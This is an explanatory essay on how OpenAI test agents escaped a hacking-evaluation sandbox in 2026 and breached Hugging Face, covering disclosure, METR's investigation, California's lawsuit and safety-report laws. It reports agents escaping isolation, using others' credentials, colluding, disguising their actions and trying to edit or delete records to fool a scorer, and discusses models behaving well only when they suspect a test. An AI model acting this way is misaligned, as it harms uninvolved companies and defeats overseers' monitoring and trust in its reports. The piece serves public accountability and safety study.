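On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that AI agents had broken into its systems. It did not know who was running them. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face and its customers had not chosen to take part in the test, so they were affected non-users, even if many of them used OpenAI's products for other purposes.

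### What OpenAI had said about its tests

California later sued OpenAI over the break-in. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while repeatedly assuring the public that it had the danger under control. The office says OpenAI claimed to monitor its models robustly and to test them in isolated computing environments, called sandboxes, that were secure enough to stop the models from doing damage outside. Even in its first statement about the break-in, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its benchmarks run "in a highly isolated environment".

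Much of this may have been true. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) explains that the company was monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, and that it had tested the sandbox. But it was not running those monitors on the tests from which the agents escaped, and it had left out its product safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Someone told that OpenAI monitored its models and put strong safeguards in its products could not have known that neither applied to some of its most dangerous tests.

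### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet and exchange messages without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security staff responded to an outage that agents had caused, without understanding that agents had escaped their isolation |
| July 16 | Hugging Face told its customers and the public about the break-in |
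| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigated an alert and connected its agents to the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public |
| July 28 | OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services |
| August 26 | OpenAI published a technical report, and outside investigators published their own |

The main attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, more than six weeks after the first warning. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs should have led it to respond sooner. It also calculates that the monitoring it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

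California and OpenAI disagree about how the company found out that it had lost control of its agents. The state alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned this only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI has said publicly that its own monitoring raised the alarm and that it then notified Hugging Face. The difference matters to anyone judging OpenAI's assurances about monitoring, because the state's version would mean that the monitoring missed the runaway agents, rather than catching them late. In both versions, Hugging Face had already found and stopped the intrusion.

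### What Hugging Face told its customers

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was fairly informative. The company told customers that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets that customers download. It admitted that it did not yet know whether they had taken customers' data, and promised to contact anyone affected directly. It also advised customers to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and to check their accounts for unusual activity, which they could do without knowing who was responsible for the break-in.

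Hugging Face had to do much of the work of finding out what had happened. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then had to use a freely available model on its own computers. In late July it published a 23-page report, which Fortune (2026) covered.

The law gave Hugging Face clearer duties to notify people than it gave OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches but has no equivalent rule requiring AI developers to tell the public when their models escape. European data protection law may also require notice if an intruder obtains personal data. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) argues that when agents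 act without instructions, responsibility should shift to whoever decided how and why to run them, taking into account whether the harm was foreseeable.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

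| What METR could examine | What was out of scope |
|---|---|
| Agents' behaviour from June 26 to July 13 | Earlier incidents during training |
| About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning | The agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems |
| More than 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged | OpenAI's investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat |

METR could therefore describe much of what the agents did. It could not say whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents in May or whether its new safeguards are adequate, and those questions matter most to the next company in Hugging Face's position.

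METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its research. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from omissions marked in the text. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its decisions about wording and redactions, although it stands by its findings.

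METR was independent enough to disagree with OpenAI, which hosted its investigation. OpenAI had written in July that all the evidence suggested the agents were looking for solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. It also found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some of the evidence was unreliable because agents had disguised their actions in parts of about 7% of the records METR assessed. The researchers also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

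Outside investigators would need more access to find the cause. The Decoder reports that METR wants them to be able to search training data for similar incidents. It also reports that experiments where a developer removes part of the training data would help show what produced the behaviour.

### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to declare the company a public nuisance and order it to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. The state is also seeking civil penalties.

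California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In July the company had told the public about "a small number of cases" in which models had used other people's exposed credentials. Both statements may be accurate, since OpenAI was still reviewing its records in July and an agent can escape control without using anyone's credentials. But a reader of the July statement would not have guessed that the total was so high. California also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents.

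OpenAI replies that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct such behaviour, and that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Its spokesman also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with the attorney general. OpenAI has published a lot, including some embarrassing details. When KQED wrote about the break-in in July, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed models escaping a test environment. Outsiders could not tell whether the others had nothing to report, much as they cannot tell why most New York employers post no bias audit. If OpenAI is right that every major laboratory has identified the problem, some of the companies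 that disclosed nothing had something to disclose.

### Safety reports and the laws behind them

Developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card, when they release a major model. It describes how they tested the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving its users. It also describes the safeguards they added and often the work of outside testers. These reports can be hundreds of pages long and are mainly useful to researchers, regulators and business customers. The developer writes the report, chooses most of the tests and generally decides what outside testers can see.

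California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, makes part of this compulsory. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of these risks and describe any role outside evaluators played. They may redact trade secrets. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar publication rules.

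Neither law guarantees the public a report on a break-in like this one. Developers publish a system card when they release a model, but OpenAI never intended to release the research model mainly responsible for the attack. California's law requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, but the regular summaries of those risks go to the state in confidence. The European Union's AI Act offers little help because, as KC and colleagues note, it excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market.

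Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. New York will allow 72 hours. These reports go to the state governments, not to the people at risk. KQED concluded that OpenAI did not have to file one in California, because the attack killed or injured nobody, caused no catastrophe and happened during a safety evaluation. The last point is debatable. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It exempts such deception only in evaluations designed to produce it, and OpenAI had designed its test to produce hacking, not deception of OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

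### When a model suspects a test

A safety report is more informative if it includes results that the developer would rather not publish. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. This behaviour is close to what OpenAI's agents did. The older model's result shows that a model can do badly on the test. Anthropic rated the new model's risk of high-stakes unsafe behaviour as low.

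But the model may have detected that it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran an alignment evaluation on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 to check whether it behaves as its developer intends. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered the possibility that it was in such an evaluation.

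An unsafe model that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over. Suppose a model never breaks the rules in tasks it classifies as likely tests, but breaks them in 40% of other tasks. If it classifies 96% of test cases and 5% of real tasks as likely tests, it will break the rules in only 1.6% of test cases but 38% of real tasks. Its test results could easily pass for those of a safe model that makes occasional mistakes, so by Bayes' rule a pass should barely change an outsider's opinion of whether a model is safe.

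The 96% does not show that Mythos 5.2 was pretending, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test and still behave as it otherwise would. The 3.1% also did not come from the British test. But Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

OpenAI's agents are a real example of models adapting to the checks they expect. According to METR, the agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work to see whether they had cheated, so they researched ways to edit or delete those records. They also knew they were in a test and attacked a real company anyway. So a model that suspects it is in a test may still behave badly, and its suspicion makes any good behaviour harder to interpret.

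Records from ordinary use would be better evidence if the model cannot alter them and does not expect anyone to check them. Only developers have these records.

### Can experts read the reports for everyone else?

The best argument for technical reports is that most people don't need to read them, because others can do it for them. Few residents looked up a factory in the toxics inventory, but journalists and campaigners did. Safety reports likewise need enough detail for experts to find weaknesses in the methods. Critics can also hold a company to what it has published. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI denied the accusation.

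The analogy with the inventory is weaker than it looks, because factories all filled in the same form, whereas each AI developer largely designs its own tests. Scientists could also measure the air outside a factory without asking permission, but the experts who know most about the break-in learned what they know by invitation, over a few days, on terms that OpenAI set.

Another objection is that the public has no say in the risk it bears, and even a perfect expert could not answer it. An expert might establish that a test has a 1% chance of ending in an attack on a stranger's computers, but that does not settle whether the stranger should have to accept that risk. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office's announcement of the suit, made the objection in terms of cost, saying that people should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's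 "unsafe experiments".

OpenAI can answer that it runs these tests partly for the public's benefit, to find out what its models can do and decide what safeguards they need before release. A developer that never tested its models for hacking would know less about the danger of releasing them, and the public couldn't vote on every test. These are good reasons to run the tests, but they don't justify running them without the monitoring that OpenAI now requires. Elected legislators could set conditions like that for all developers, which would give the public some say in the testing.

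### The five questions

Hugging Face's notice reached the people who could act on it, while OpenAI's reports reached mostly specialists. OpenAI also promised to notify the owners of other services directly, but the users of those services depend on the owners to pass the warning on. California alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. The people whose information is in those databases may never have heard of the incident.

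OpenAI had signs of trouble in May, but Hugging Face got no warning in time and had to discover the attack itself. Safety reports would not have helped, because developers publish them when they release a model, and this one was still being tested.

Outsiders could check some of OpenAI's account because METR saw the agents' records. The investigation depended on OpenAI's consent, and California says that even subpoenas have not produced a full list of incidents.

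Hugging Face and its customers had no influence over whether or how OpenAI ran the test. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its training, tightened its sandboxes and began requiring monitoring of similar tests. These changes could protect other companies, but OpenAI chose them itself and can relax them unless a court or legislature intervenes.

California's suit could provide an unusual remedy because it targets OpenAI's assurances as well as the attack. If the court finds that the company misled the public about the safety of its tests, other developers will have a reason to be more careful about what they claim. Penalties would not compensate Hugging Face's customers for the time they spent replacing tokens and checking accounts, and anyone with other losses would probably have to bring a separate claim.
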